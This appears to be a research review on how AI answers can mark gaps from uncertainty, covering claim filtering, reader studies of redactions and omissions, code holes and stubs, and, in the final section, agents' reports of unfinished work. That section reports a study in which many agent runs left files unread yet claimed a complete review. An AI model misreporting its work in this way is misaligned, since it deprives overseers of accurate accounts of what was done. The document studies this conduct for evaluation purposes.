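GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, did better. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) let the model search again before answering if needed, then applied the same kind of filter. On the Google search questions, the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose from 65% without a filter to 89% at the 95% target, so the filter did more than produce blanks. But the share of all answers that were non-empty fell from 100% to 17%.

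For every 100 questions, the unfiltered system gave about 65 fully supported answers and 35 with at least one unsupported claim. The filtered system gave about 15 fully supported answers, 2 with an unsupported claim and 83 blanks. Filtering can't make a fully supported answer unsupported, so it must have blanked at least 50 of the original 65. It left fewer blanks on a set of trivia questions, where 51% of answers were non-empty and 96% of those were fully supported, compared with 85% before filtering.

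Part of this loss comes from the experimental design. Both studies used 60 questions per dataset and repeatedly split them into 30 for setting the threshold and 30 for testing. With 30 examples, a 95% target requires the largest of the 30 thresholds, so one confident false claim can decide how much the filter deletes. The scores are also crude. They measure how closely a claim resembles a retrieved document and how well that document matched the search. Changing 1901 to 1903 in a sentence would probably barely change its score. Better scores and more examples should preserve more content, but these studies don't show how much. Language models also supplied the labels, and each model checked its own answers, so the support figures may be too high.

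A different kind of guarantee leaves out the blanks. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, estimate a lower limit on the chance that an answer is correct when the model chooses to answer. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the limit is

(share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered

If a model is right 60% of the time, keeps 75% of its correct answers and answers half the questions, at most 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90% of the answers it gives can be correct. Blanks alone can't raise this limit. In tests on six datasets, the method's answers were correct 75% of the time on average, but it keeps or withholds each answer as a whole, so it can't save the reliable parts of an answer it withholds.

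*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies the same idea to individual claims about images. It counts the errors among the labelled claims above a threshold and computes a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. If no claims pass, it sets the limit at 100%, so an empty output can't count as a success. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% would take 59 accepted claims with no errors if the threshold were set in advance, or 117 if the system chose among 20 thresholds. The calculation treats claims as independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same answer, because errors tend to cluster.

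### Whether the filter should mark what it removes

In the last step of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into fluent text. In one of their examples, the original biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gave a birth date and birthplace and said he had been nominated three times for a literary award. The filtered version omits these details without marking the gaps, so it reads like a complete short biography.

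In another example, the user asked about John Estes. The original answer listed four people with that name and said that more information was needed to tell which one the user meant. The filtered version describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Each remaining claim may be true, but a user who meant someone else no longer learns that the name is ambiguous.

The guarantee holds for the final text only if the merging step adds no claims. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that a model asked to repair filtered text may invent new ones. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of kept claims next to the text so that users can check the rewriting. Leaving the original sentences in place and putting a bracket where each removed claim was would avoid most of the rewriting and show what is missing.

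Marks wouldn't change the threshold or the claims the filter keeps, so the guarantee for those claims would still hold. But a mark can itself imply something false. If a model invents a wife for someone who never married, "[wife's name left out]" still implies a marriage. For Valpy, "[number of award nominations left out]" would imply that he had been nominated. A safer mark names only the topic, such as "[awards not confirmed]", and the system should check its wording like any other claim.

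The wording also shouldn't suggest that the missing material was wrong. For GPT-6 Luna's answers to the Google search questions, about 76% of the claims had support before filtering, and meeting the 95% target left about 11% of the claims. Roughly three-quarters of the deleted claims therefore had support, so the label "[error removed]" would usually be false. An accurate label would be "[detail not confirmed]".

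With so many deletions, one note could cover the minor omissions, and separate marks could show where details the user asked about are missing. CROP needs only one mark, because everything it withholds comes after a single point. If a filter removes everything, the system should tell the user that it drafted an answer but couldn't confirm any of it, since a blank could also mean that the search failed.

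## How readers interpret gaps

A reader who sees "[year not known]" may suspect the writer of hiding something, overlook the bracket, fill in a year from memory, or assume that someone has checked everything else. Much of the evidence about these mistakes comes from research on government documents and advertisements. The closest experiment on AI answers compared removing doubtful text with highlighting it.

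### Removing doubtful text or highlighting it

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, asked 148 of their IBM colleagues to imagine they were journalists writing about people who were almost always unfamiliar to them. Each participant read four short ChatGPT biographies, presented in one of five ways, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check them. After each biography, the participant judged whether one claim from ChatGPT's original answer was true. In the table, trust is an average rating from 1 to 5. Appropriate reliance is the share of judgments in which people accepted a true claim or rejected a false one.

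| Presentation | Example | Trust | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950 | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful text highlighted | The same, with the doubtful part in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable text highlighted | The same, with the reliable part in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful text removed | He studied architecture [..] | 3.87 | 86% |
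| Doubtful text made vaguer | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the system significantly more when it removed the doubtful text or made it vaguer than when it used any of the other three presentations. They also made better judgments than people who saw the doubtful text in orange, but neither method did significantly better than the plain answer's 78%. This measure therefore doesn't support Do and Geyer's conclusion that both methods calibrate trust better than a plain answer. The plain answer and the orange highlights didn't differ significantly either.

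The results for false claims alone are weaker still. People who read the vaguer biographies accepted significantly fewer false claims than people who saw orange highlights, but people who read the biographies with gaps did not. The people who saw highlights may have scored low because they opened Wikipedia in only 37% of tasks, compared with 56% to 60% in the other groups. That difference could be chance, but it fits with people relying on the colours instead of checking.

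The higher trust was deserved because human annotators had already labelled every claim, so the system removed every error and nothing else. The original biographies averaged 34 claims, of which about 15 were wrong, and the edited ones had no known errors. A real detector would do worse. One as accurate as Obeso and colleagues' stronger probe would leave an average of about 21 claims in these biographies, 4 of them wrong. If readers trusted such a text as much as an error-free one, some of their trust would be misplaced.

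The experiment also can't show what effect the brackets had, because Do and Geyer didn't include a group that read the shortened text without them. People who read the version with gaps may have done well because they had never read the false claims they later had to judge. That is a benefit of removing errors, but removing them without marking the gaps might have worked just as well.

The request in the study was always for a general biography, so nobody needed a particular missing detail, and the participants knew too little about the subjects to easily tell what was missing. They rated the version with gaps 3.07 out of 5 for completeness and the plain answer 3.45, which wasn't a significant difference. Do and Geyer suggest that people who knew something important was missing might have given lower ratings. The participants all worked for one technology company, and 110 of the 148 had studied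 or worked with AI, so other readers may react differently.

### Suspecting that something is hidden

In *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues tested how people interpret redactions, the black boxes that officials put over secret text. They used the case of TWA Flight 800, which exploded shortly after leaving New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but some people believe that a US Navy missile hit the plane and that the government covered it up.

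In the first experiment, about 2,500 people recruited online read a short account of the crash and the missile theory. A third of them then read three government documents that supported the official explanation. Another third read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so the boxes hid no text. The rest read recipes. Everyone then rated several statements about the crash, and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 the strongest belief in a conspiracy.

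| What people read | First experiment, no reason given | Second experiment, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 2.64 |
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 | 2.35 |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 2.50 |

In the first experiment, the documents without boxes lowered belief in a conspiracy by 0.28 compared with the recipes. With boxes, they lowered it by only 0.08, which wasn't a significant change. Of the people who saw the boxes, 24% leaned towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 18% of those who didn't. Both groups spent almost the same time reading, so the boxes don't seem to have discouraged people from reading. The effect was no larger among people who were prone to conspiracy theories in general.

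The second experiment, with about 2,500 new participants, added a note saying that the government had removed details of airline procedures and military operations to protect aviation safety and national security. Belief was still significantly higher with the boxes than without them, by 0.15 compared with 0.20 in the first experiment. The small difference between these results could easily be chance, and the experiments took place more than a year apart, so they don't show that giving a reason helped.

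The reason may have failed because it confirmed readers' suspicion that the government was keeping back something it knew. When a model leaves a gap because it doubts a date, it has no reliable date to hide. "[I don't know the year]" makes that clear, while "[year withheld]" suggests that the model knows the year and is hiding it. Nyhan and colleagues didn't test a reason based on ignorance, such as a lost record, so it is unclear how much suspicion an honest "I don't know" would remove.

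Whether a gap makes readers suspicious must also depend on the topic. The effect was small even for a crash that was already the subject of a conspiracy theory, and few people would suspect a cover-up if an answer left a gap about Marie Curie's prize. But chatbots do sometimes withhold information because of their makers' policies, so a user who asks about a politician's finances and gets an unexplained gap has some grounds for wondering whether the chatbot lacks reliable information or is withholding it.

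### Not noticing what is missing

When nothing marks the gap, people tend to make the opposite mistake and judge incomplete information as if it were complete, which psychologists call omission neglect. In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022) showed students an advertisement for a holiday in Cancún that listed five features, including an ocean view and free internet. Some students said straight away how likely they were to choose the holiday. Others first had to rate those five features and four more that the advertisement left out.

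Thinking about the missing features made the holiday less attractive. Among students in a neutral mood, the average likelihood of choosing it fell from 5.9 to 4.7 out of 7, and the wish for more information rose from 4.5 to 5.9. An earlier experiment with pens and calculators gave similar results. The study was mainly about mood, and students the researchers had put in a good mood seemed to notice the missing features without help. Mantel and colleagues also cite earlier findings that experts are more likely to notice such omissions. This suggests that marks help beginners most, who are also more likely to need an answer.

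The experiment supports marking gaps, but a bracket may work less well than the researchers' prompt did. Rating four missing features one by one forces people to think about each, whereas a reader can easily skip a bracket. The prompt also named what was missing, so "[hotel prices not found]" may have more effect than "[..]".

Even people who know that someone has left something out may not draw the right conclusion. Suppose inspectors grade restaurants A, B or C, and each restaurant decides whether to display its grade. The A restaurants will all display theirs, so diners should take a missing grade to mean B or C. That gives the B restaurants a reason to display theirs too, so in the end a missing grade should mean C. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this kind of reasoning in a laboratory game. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad,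 as the theory predicts, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

Players in this game trusted the senders too much, while the black boxes in the crash documents made readers trust the government less. The gaps in the game weren't hidden either, so visibility can't fully explain the difference. The readers had just read that some people suspected the government of lying, and the players had no such warning. A gap in a chatbot's answer may likewise confirm whatever the user already thinks of the chatbot.

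Users have little chance to learn from experience what a chatbot's gaps mean. A user who looks up a year that the chatbot left out learns the year, but not whether the chatbot would have got it right. The wording of the answer therefore has to make clear what the gap means.

### Filling the gap and trusting the rest

Readers may fill a gap with a guess. Mantel and colleagues give some indirect evidence of this for unmarked gaps. In the experiment with pens and calculators, students in a neutral mood who rated the product's unmentioned features after saying whether they would buy it gave them about 5 out of 7, as though they assumed those features were good too. Students who rated the features before deciding gave them about 4. Pointing out the gap may have made students more cautious, but those who rated the features after deciding may just have wanted their ratings to match their decision.

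Do and Geyer's participants judged claims that the experimenters supplied. They didn't have to fill a gap themselves, for example by writing 1901 in it. A direct test could give people biographies with gaps and no access to sources, ask them to write a summary, and count how many of the missing details they added and how many of those were wrong. Neither Do and Geyer nor Mantel and colleagues ran such a test.

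The other danger is that readers take everything outside the gaps as verified. The nearest evidence comes from *U-Lens*, in which Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that highlights doubtful passages in long AI answers, ranks them by how much they need checking and suggests how to check each one. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used it to check an answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. In interviews, six of them worried that the highlights broke up their reading or drew attention away from the rest. One said they did not read the unmarked text very carefully, and another said that if the tool failed to mark a sentence with an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But one participant spent extra time looking for problems that the tool had missed.

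These comments are about highlights, and Mei and colleagues didn't measure how many unmarked errors people missed. Readers could miss more of them with gaps, because removing the doubtful text suggests that the system has already done the checking, whereas a highlight leaves it to the reader.

Do and Geyer's results give some reason for optimism, because their readers didn't treat the text around the gaps as beyond question. People who read the biographies with gaps opened Wikipedia in 59% of tasks, compared with 58% for the plain answer. They also rated the text's correctness at only 3.77 out of 5, although it contained no errors according to the annotators' labels. In the crash experiments, black boxes even made the surrounding text less convincing.

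A reader who sees "I left out two dates I wasn't sure of" may assume that the other dates are reliable. A model can reduce this risk by describing what it has and hasn't done, for example by adding "I haven't checked the rest against a source", if that is true. This matters most when the model is overconfident, because its worst errors are then in the text it kept.

### Models as readers

The next reader of an answer is often another model, which may summarise the answer, check it or use it in a longer task. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice missing text in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code, then gave each model the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average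 F1 score of 71%, a measure lowered by both missed lines and false alarms.

Added text was much easier to detect than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, three models found almost all of them, with F1 scores of nearly 99.5%. The researchers suggest that this is because language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text, and a missing line leaves nothing to attend to.

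To test this idea, they replaced each removed line with a placeholder. The table shows the three models' average F1 scores in this test.

| Model | No placeholder | Ten underscores | "<missing line>" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |

Averaged over the models and both placeholders, scores rose by 35.7% in relative terms, and the absolute average went from about 48% to 63%. Every model scored higher with "<missing line>" than with the underscores, so the wording helped too. These results fit the explanation about attention but don't prove it, because a placeholder also makes the task easier by showing the model where to look.

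Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because scattered single gaps are harder to find than long runs of missing lines. If so, a single unmarked omission in an answer is close to the hardest kind for a model to find.

A later test had much better results on two of the three kinds of text. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on describing machine-learning tests so that others can repeat them, reran 3,278 of the examples with a different model. According to Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a leaderboard page, the model scored 99% on poems, 100% on numbers and 45% on code. (The page names the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the Claude model in the table, so the name may be wrong.)

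The low score for code came from false alarms. The model listed an average of 13.1 missing lines per example when only 3.8 were missing, and the counts in *Croissant Tasks* imply that it found nearly all the lines that were actually missing. With a less specific prompt, it listed 26. A model that reports gaps everywhere is not much more useful than one that misses them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) both report that models still have trouble with omissions when they grade other models' work.

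In all these tests of missing lines, the model had the original text to compare with. A model that receives only "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize" has no original, so a mark may be its only sign that the writer left out a year. The tests also don't show what a model does after finding a mark. A model that summarises "[year not known]" might keep the gap, drop it or fill in a year from its training. Dropping the gap or filling it in would undo the benefit of marking it.

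### Wording, placement and number

Do and Geyer chose the mark "[..]" after interviewing six people about how to remove doubtful text. The interviewees saw unmarked removal, "[..]" and a longer label, "[text removed due to uncertainty]". Most preferred "[..]" because they wanted few distractions but also wanted to know that text had been removed. One pointed out that the sentences on either side of a removal might not fit together, which would puzzle a reader who didn't know that text was missing.

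Six people's preferences don't show that readers understand "[..]". Editors use a similar mark to shorten quotations, so a reader could easily assume that the model had cut a dull passage. The advertisement experiments and the placeholder tests both support naming what is missing, which a short label such as "[year uncertain, left out]" would do. If an answer has many gaps, the model could use "[..]" throughout and explain it once at the top.

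People also want a brief reason for the doubt. Before designing their tool, Mei and colleagues watched 12 people read long AI answers and asked what would help. Some wanted the model to explain why it was unsure. But in the later test, 8 of the 18 users found the tool's explanations too long or repetitive, and one said the most important thing was why the system thought there was a problem.

Readers may find a gap less frustrating if the answer also says what it does cover. Do and Geyer describe a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues that compared ways for a chatbot to refuse a request. People found "While I can't provide specifics on A, I can discuss B" less frustrating than a plain apology. A model that can't reliably give the year of Curie's prize could write, "I'm not sure of the year, but I can tell you what she won it for."

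Doubtful text can be made vaguer instead of being replaced with a marked gap, but readers may still notice the vagueness. Some of the 12 people whom Mei and colleagues watched found vague or poorly explained statements hard to trust. Exact dates, names and numbers also made them suspicious, partly because they expected models to invent such details. Do and Geyer's readers trusted the vaguer biographies as much as the ones with gaps, so vagueness doesn't always cause doubt. Its effect may depend on whether the reader needed the exact detail.

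The evidence on placement favours marking the exact words. Mei and colleagues compared their tool with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Their tool could mark a single date or phrase, and nine of the 18 users said this made the possible problem clearer. It also listed the marked passages beside the text, most doubtful first, and 16 users relied on the list, scores or highlights to decide where to start. An answer with gaps could similarly leave each gap where it belongs and list the important ones at the end, so that a reader who skims still sees them.

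Too many marks make it hard to know where to look. Users of the simpler display complained that it often marked too many sentences as doubtful. Each person could make five checks, and they wasted an average of 1.75 on passages without errors when using the simpler display, compared with 0.13 when using the new tool. With the new tool they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 73% of the passages they checked, compared with 63% with the simpler display, but this difference wasn't significant. The new tool changed the number, size and order of the marks as well as the explanations, so it's unclear from the study which change reduced the effort.

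It is less clear how many gaps readers will tolerate. In Do and Geyer's study, biographies of around 150 words lost about 15 claims, yet readers didn't rate them as significantly less complete or coherent. That is encouraging, but these readers hardly knew the subjects and had no use for the missing details. Nyhan and colleagues left the number and position of black boxes for later research, so their experiments don't show whether more boxes would have caused more suspicion.

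As a compromise, Do and Geyer also suggest hiding the doubtful text until the reader moves the mouse over it. This would suit several of the people Mei and colleagues interviewed, who wanted details only when they asked for them. Curie's biography would show a gap for the year, and "1901" would appear only if the reader chose to look.

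## Code with holes

Code suits marked gaps, which programmers call holes, because many programming tools will not run a program with a piece missing, whereas a reader can skip over "[year not known]" in a biography. Code also has clear boundaries for holes, because the grammar of a programming language divides a program into nested units: files contain functions, functions contain statements, and statements contain expressions. Standard software called a parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which is a tree of these units.

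Removing a whole branch of the syntax tree leaves well-formed code around the hole. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) gives the example of `print([1,2,3])`. A system that cut the code off at the first uncertain token might leave `print([??`, with the brackets unclosed. One that removed whole branches would leave `print([??])` or `print(??)`, so the programmer can see what kind of thing is missing.

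### Holes that stop a program and stubs that let it run

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, describe pricing code in which VIP customers get a discount but nothing gives the rate. A model that has to write something might produce this:

```
if customer.is_vip:
    rate = 0.8
else:
    rate = 1.0
total = basket * rate
```

The 0.8 is a guess. If the model leaves a hole instead, the type of hole determines how soon anyone notices it.

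| What stands in for the missing part | What happens | When someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| A typed hole, such as `_` in the language Haskell | The compiler stops and names the type of value it needs | Before the program runs |
| `sorry` in the proof language Lean | Lean accepts the proof and prints a warning | When someone reads the warning |
| `raise NotImplementedError` in Python | The program stops with an error | When the first VIP customer pays |
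| `rate = 0.8  # TODO: check` | The program runs | When someone reads the comment |
| `rate = 0.8` | The program runs | When someone checks a bill |

A compiler, which checks and translates a program before it runs, can detect a missing expression but not a wrong discount, because 0.8 is a valid number. Tools therefore find a hole much more easily than the guess it replaces. In prose, finding either one usually takes an attentive reader.

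The Python error helps only if that line runs. A test of an ordinary customer buying one item will pass, and the hole will go unnoticed until a VIP customer reaches the checkout. A failed checkout is embarrassing for the shop, but probably better than charging the wrong price for months.

Mathematicians use "sorry" to write the outline of a proof and fill in the steps later. In the proof that √2 is irrational, a model could put "sorry" where it has to show that p is even, and Lean would still check the steps around it. But Lean's warning about a "sorry" is easy to ignore, so someone who checks only that Lean accepts the file could mistake an unfinished proof for a finished one. Lean also has a command that lists everything a theorem assumes, including any "sorry" in the results it depends on, directly or indirectly.

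The last two rows of the table are stubs, stand-ins that return a plausible value. Programmers often write them deliberately because they can't test the rest of the checkout without some rate. A stub causes trouble when it stays in the finished program and nobody remembers it was a stand-in. One way to avoid this is to require other code to supply the rate, so the program can't calculate a total until someone has chosen a number.

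### Grammformer: leaving branches unexpanded

A model also has to decide where the holes go. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and is trained on almost no code with holes, so it can't reliably continue after one. *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2021) introduces Grammformer, which generates code by working down the syntax tree instead.

Grammformer starts with a single unit, such as "expression", and repeats two steps. One part of the model picks a unit to expand, or stops. The other part writes out what that unit contains, which can include smaller units to expand later. When the model stops, every unit it hasn't expanded becomes a hole. In one example, it turns an expression into a product, fills in most of the pieces and stops at `r = x * (■ - foo(args))`, where ■ is the hole.

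To score suggestions with holes, Guo and colleagues use a measure called RegexAcc:

RegexAcc = match × (symbols in the suggestion, not counting holes) / (symbols in the correct line)

The match is 1 if filling each hole with some text can produce the correct line, and 0 otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, the programmer wants `ID = sys.argv[2]`, which reads a value that the user typed when starting the program. The line has eight symbols if each name, number and punctuation mark counts as one.

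| Suggestion | Match | RegexAcc |
|---|---|---|
| `ID = sys.argv[2]` | 1 | 8/8 = 1 |
| `■ = sys.argv[2]` | 1 | 7/8 ≈ 0.88 |
| `■ = sys.argv[■]` | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| `■` | 1 | 0/8 = 0 |
| `target = sys.argv[2]` | 0 | 0 |

Grammformer produced the second suggestion. A model that can only stop early has to end its suggestion at the variable name, even though the rest of the line is predictable.

RegexAcc gives no credit for seven correct symbols if one name is wrong. It would also give no credit to a different line that does the same job. Early in training, almost every suggestion scores 0, which gives the model little to learn from. The reward is therefore the average of RegexAcc and ROUGE, a measure of overlapping text that gives partial credit. When Guo and colleagues rewarded RegexAcc alone, that score rose from 0.47 to 0.51 on C#, but the average suggestion shrank from 7.5 symbols to 5.8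 because the model had learned to make safer suggestions.

On C#, an ordinary left-to-right model scored 0.42. A version that could stop early scored 0.45, but its suggestions averaged only 5.3 symbols. The gain on Python was smaller, from 0.17 for the ordinary model to 0.21 for Grammformer. A model that expanded units in random order and stopped at a fixed probability scored 0.45 on C#, so it helped to let the model learn where to stop. Guo and colleagues didn't test Grammformer on programmers.

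### PAC prediction sets: cutting until the right program fits

Khakhar and colleagues treat a program with holes as the set of all programs that can be made by filling the holes. They cut branches from a finished program's syntax tree, leaving holes, until the set contains the correct program with a chosen probability. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), and the method is related to conformal filtering.

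1. The model writes a complete program, and a parser builds its tree.
2. Each end point of the tree gets a doubt score, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Likely code scores near 0.
3. For each of many thresholds, an optimiser cuts as little of the tree as possible to bring the total doubt of what remains below the threshold. It can make only a few cuts, often just one.
4. On examples with known answers, the system counts how often the correct program no longer fits the remaining code. It picks the threshold that cuts least while keeping these failures below a limit.

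With 100 labelled examples and a target of 15% failures, the method allows at most 6 failures. This margin gives 99% confidence that the true failure rate is no more than 15%.

Their main example is a database query that should count the car models made in the United States. The correct query links a table of countries to a table of car makers, and then to a table of models. The model forgot the last table, so its query counts makers. The method cuts two branches and leaves:

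`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1 JOIN ?? on ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"`

The correct query fits, but only if the first hole contains the whole makers table, the condition that links it to the countries, and the start of a second link. Most programmers would see room for one table and one condition, write in the makers table, and recreate the original mistake. This can happen even when the guarantee holds, because it only requires that the holes can be filled correctly.

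The method also removes a lot of code. At a 15% target, it cut about 45% of the tree for database queries and 55% for Python. A simpler method that made the most promising cut at each step removed about 55% and 65%. Before any cuts, about 70% of the models' queries and 74% of their Python programs were correct. Even if the method had deleted every wrong query completely, it would still have removed about a fifth of the average correct one. Khakhar and colleagues attribute much of the loss to errors in the models, PICARD and Codex, which are both long out of date. Better models would need fewer cuts, but only if their probabilities also showed which parts were wrong.

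### R-U-SURE: treating samples as possible users

Grammformer needs special training, and the PAC method needs labelled examples. R-U-SURE, the system from Johnson and colleagues whose scoring of flagged code was mentioned earlier, needs only an ordinary model that can write several completions. In the main test, it collects 31 completions, shows the programmer the most likely one, and treats all 31 as programs she might have in mind. It then looks for the markings that would be most useful to her on average across those 31 possibilities.

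If 40% of the samples set the VIP rate to 0.8 and the rest use other values, marking the rate helps users who wanted another number and is only a minor inconvenience to those who wanted 0.8. If the line that calculates the total is the same in all the samples, it stays unmarked.

Trying every set of markings is impossible, because a suggestion of 50 tokens has 2⁵⁰ of them, more than a quadrillion. R-U-SURE handles each sample separately. It builds a diagram whose paths cover every way of editing the suggestion into that sample, with every choice of markings, and finds the best path. The best markings for different samples usually conflict, so the algorithm adjusts the score for each mark, sample by sample, until the choices match. If they never do, it decides the marks one at a time.

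Johnson and colleagues tested the system on 45,000 completions in four programming languages. The table shows usefulness relative to a suggestion with no marks, which scores 0.

| Method | Usefulness | F1 for predicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as much as possible | 81.8 | 12.7 |
| Mark tokens with a probability below 70% | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| Mark everything after the total probability falls below 70% | 83.5 | 37.3 |
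| R-U-SURE | 84.4 | 72.1 |

A system that marks everything it can gets 97% of R-U-SURE's usefulness score, so that score hardly distinguishes it from a careful system. The F1 scores are better evidence that R-U-SURE's marks are in the right places.

The same method can choose where to cut a suggestion short, and there too it kept more correct code than simpler rules did for the same amount of wrong code. It can also pick out the function calls a programmer will probably need when the surrounding code is unpredictable. In that task, its suggestions averaged 3.6 correct tokens and 2.1 incorrect ones, while listing every call averaged 1.2 correct and 3.0 incorrect.

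R-U-SURE took between a second and a minute per suggestion, which is too slow for someone typing. But Johnson and colleagues report training a faster model to imitate it with similar accuracy. Like other sampling methods, R-U-SURE misses mistakes that appear in every sample.

### What programmers do with marks and holes

Marks save time only if they point to code that needs changing. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to repair flawed Python from Codex in three short tasks. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability, and one with highlights on the tokens that earlier programmers had tended to edit.

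| Average per task | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, with a limit of 10 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People worked significantly faster with likely edits marked than with unlikely tokens marked. The speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting unlikely tokens had no measurable benefit. In a task about writing numbers in base 7, it marked correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, while the only token marked as a likely edit was a stray "0" that made every result wrong. As in prose, a word may be unlikely because it is one of several good choices.

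The likely edits came from six people who had already solved the same tasks, an advantage no real tool would have. People may also have relied too much on the highlights. Deleting the stray "0" passed all the tests but left one unusual case broken. About the same share of people made this mistake with each kind of highlight, but those who saw the likely edits submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes instead of 7.5 without highlights.

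One participant complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line. A hole at least shows that something has to go there. The study had no version with holes, but Zhu and colleagues at the technology company Tencent have since tested them on a large scale. They looked at 3 million code suggestions and found that in 61% of cases, programmers either edited the suggestion after accepting it or rejected it and then wrote something very similar. They trained models to leave holes that a programmer can jump between with the Tab key, and compared such a model with one that always writes complete code.

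| Average per suggestion | Complete code | With holes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read and edit | 3.3 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Cursor movements | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Length in tokens | 11.1 | 12.5 |

The comparison covers 1.8 million real interactions, so chance isn't a concern. It is less clear how much of the saving comes from the holes. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues measured how much suggestions from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, differed from what programmers finally wrote. The difference was 61% for the original model, 39% after training on programmers' corrected code without holes, and 38% after similar training with holes. A further round of training reduced it to 36%. Nearly all the improvement came from learning what programmers write. However, this measure counts characters, so it misses any time that a hole saves by showing where to type.

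Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling a hole takes about 0.63 to 0.69 times as much effort as correcting a wrong guess. Under the earlier rule for abstaining, a model should then leave a hole when its best guess has less than about a one in three chance of being right. But the true ratio could be quite different, because they calculated it by dividing the averages in the table, which include suggestions that needed no correction and suggestions with no hole.

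They also tried replacing every token below a fixed confidence threshold with a hole. This gave no net benefit because the badly placed holes cancelled out the good ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues' highlights failed for much the same reason.

### Gaps from doubt and gaps that save effort

Many programmers dislike placeholders. In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and would write half a function followed by a comment such as "rest of the code here". OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and in January 2024 released a version meant to finish more of its tasks. Users might also object to a model that leaves holes on purpose.

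But those users were mostly complaining about missing code that the model could have written. Leaving out 40 similar cases shifts work from the model to the user, whereas leaving out an unknown discount rate avoids a guess. The two kinds of gap can look the same. A simple test is to ask the model to fill the gap several times. If it writes the same working code each time, it should have included that code in its original answer.

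People seem able to tell whether the code missing from a hole is obvious. Zhu and colleagues had professional annotators check each hole in their test set and remove examples where the missing code was obvious. When annotators checked each other's examples, they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80.

Training can discourage lazy gaps without banning holes. Zhu and colleagues' training targets have holes only where an earlier model's suggestion differed from what the programmer finally wrote. A suggestion identical to the target earns 1 point. If a hole hides x characters that the target spells out, the penalty is

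1 − 1/(1 + 0.1x)

The penalty is 0.23 points for hiding 3 characters and 0.80 for hiding 40. After training, the Qwen model left a hole in 68% of the examples where the annotators wanted one and in none of the ordinary completions.

A model that learns never to leave placeholders may do worse than one that leaves too many. It still won't have the VIP rate, so it will make up a value such as 0.8, and the code will look complete to the user.

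The reason for a gap should be next to it, so that the programmer can tell whether she needs to supply a fact ("VIP rate not given in the request") or just decide whether she wants the rest written out ("the other 40 cases follow the same pattern"). The second kind of gap can be useful when she wants to see only the lines that changed, but if she pastes the answer over her existing file, she will delete the code that the comment stood for.

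A coding agent can search files and run programs, so it has less reason to leave holes than a tool that completes one line. It can look for the rate in the shop's settings or old invoices. The holes that remain should mostly be decisions that belong to the user.

### When an agent calls unfinished work done

People who hand a whole task to an agent often read only its final report, so the most important gap may be a sentence missing from it, such as "I didn't check the last 12 files".

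*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. All the files fitted within the models' limits, so the agents could have read every one. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. The table shows how some agents reported these incomplete reviews.

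| Model | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| All 12 models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

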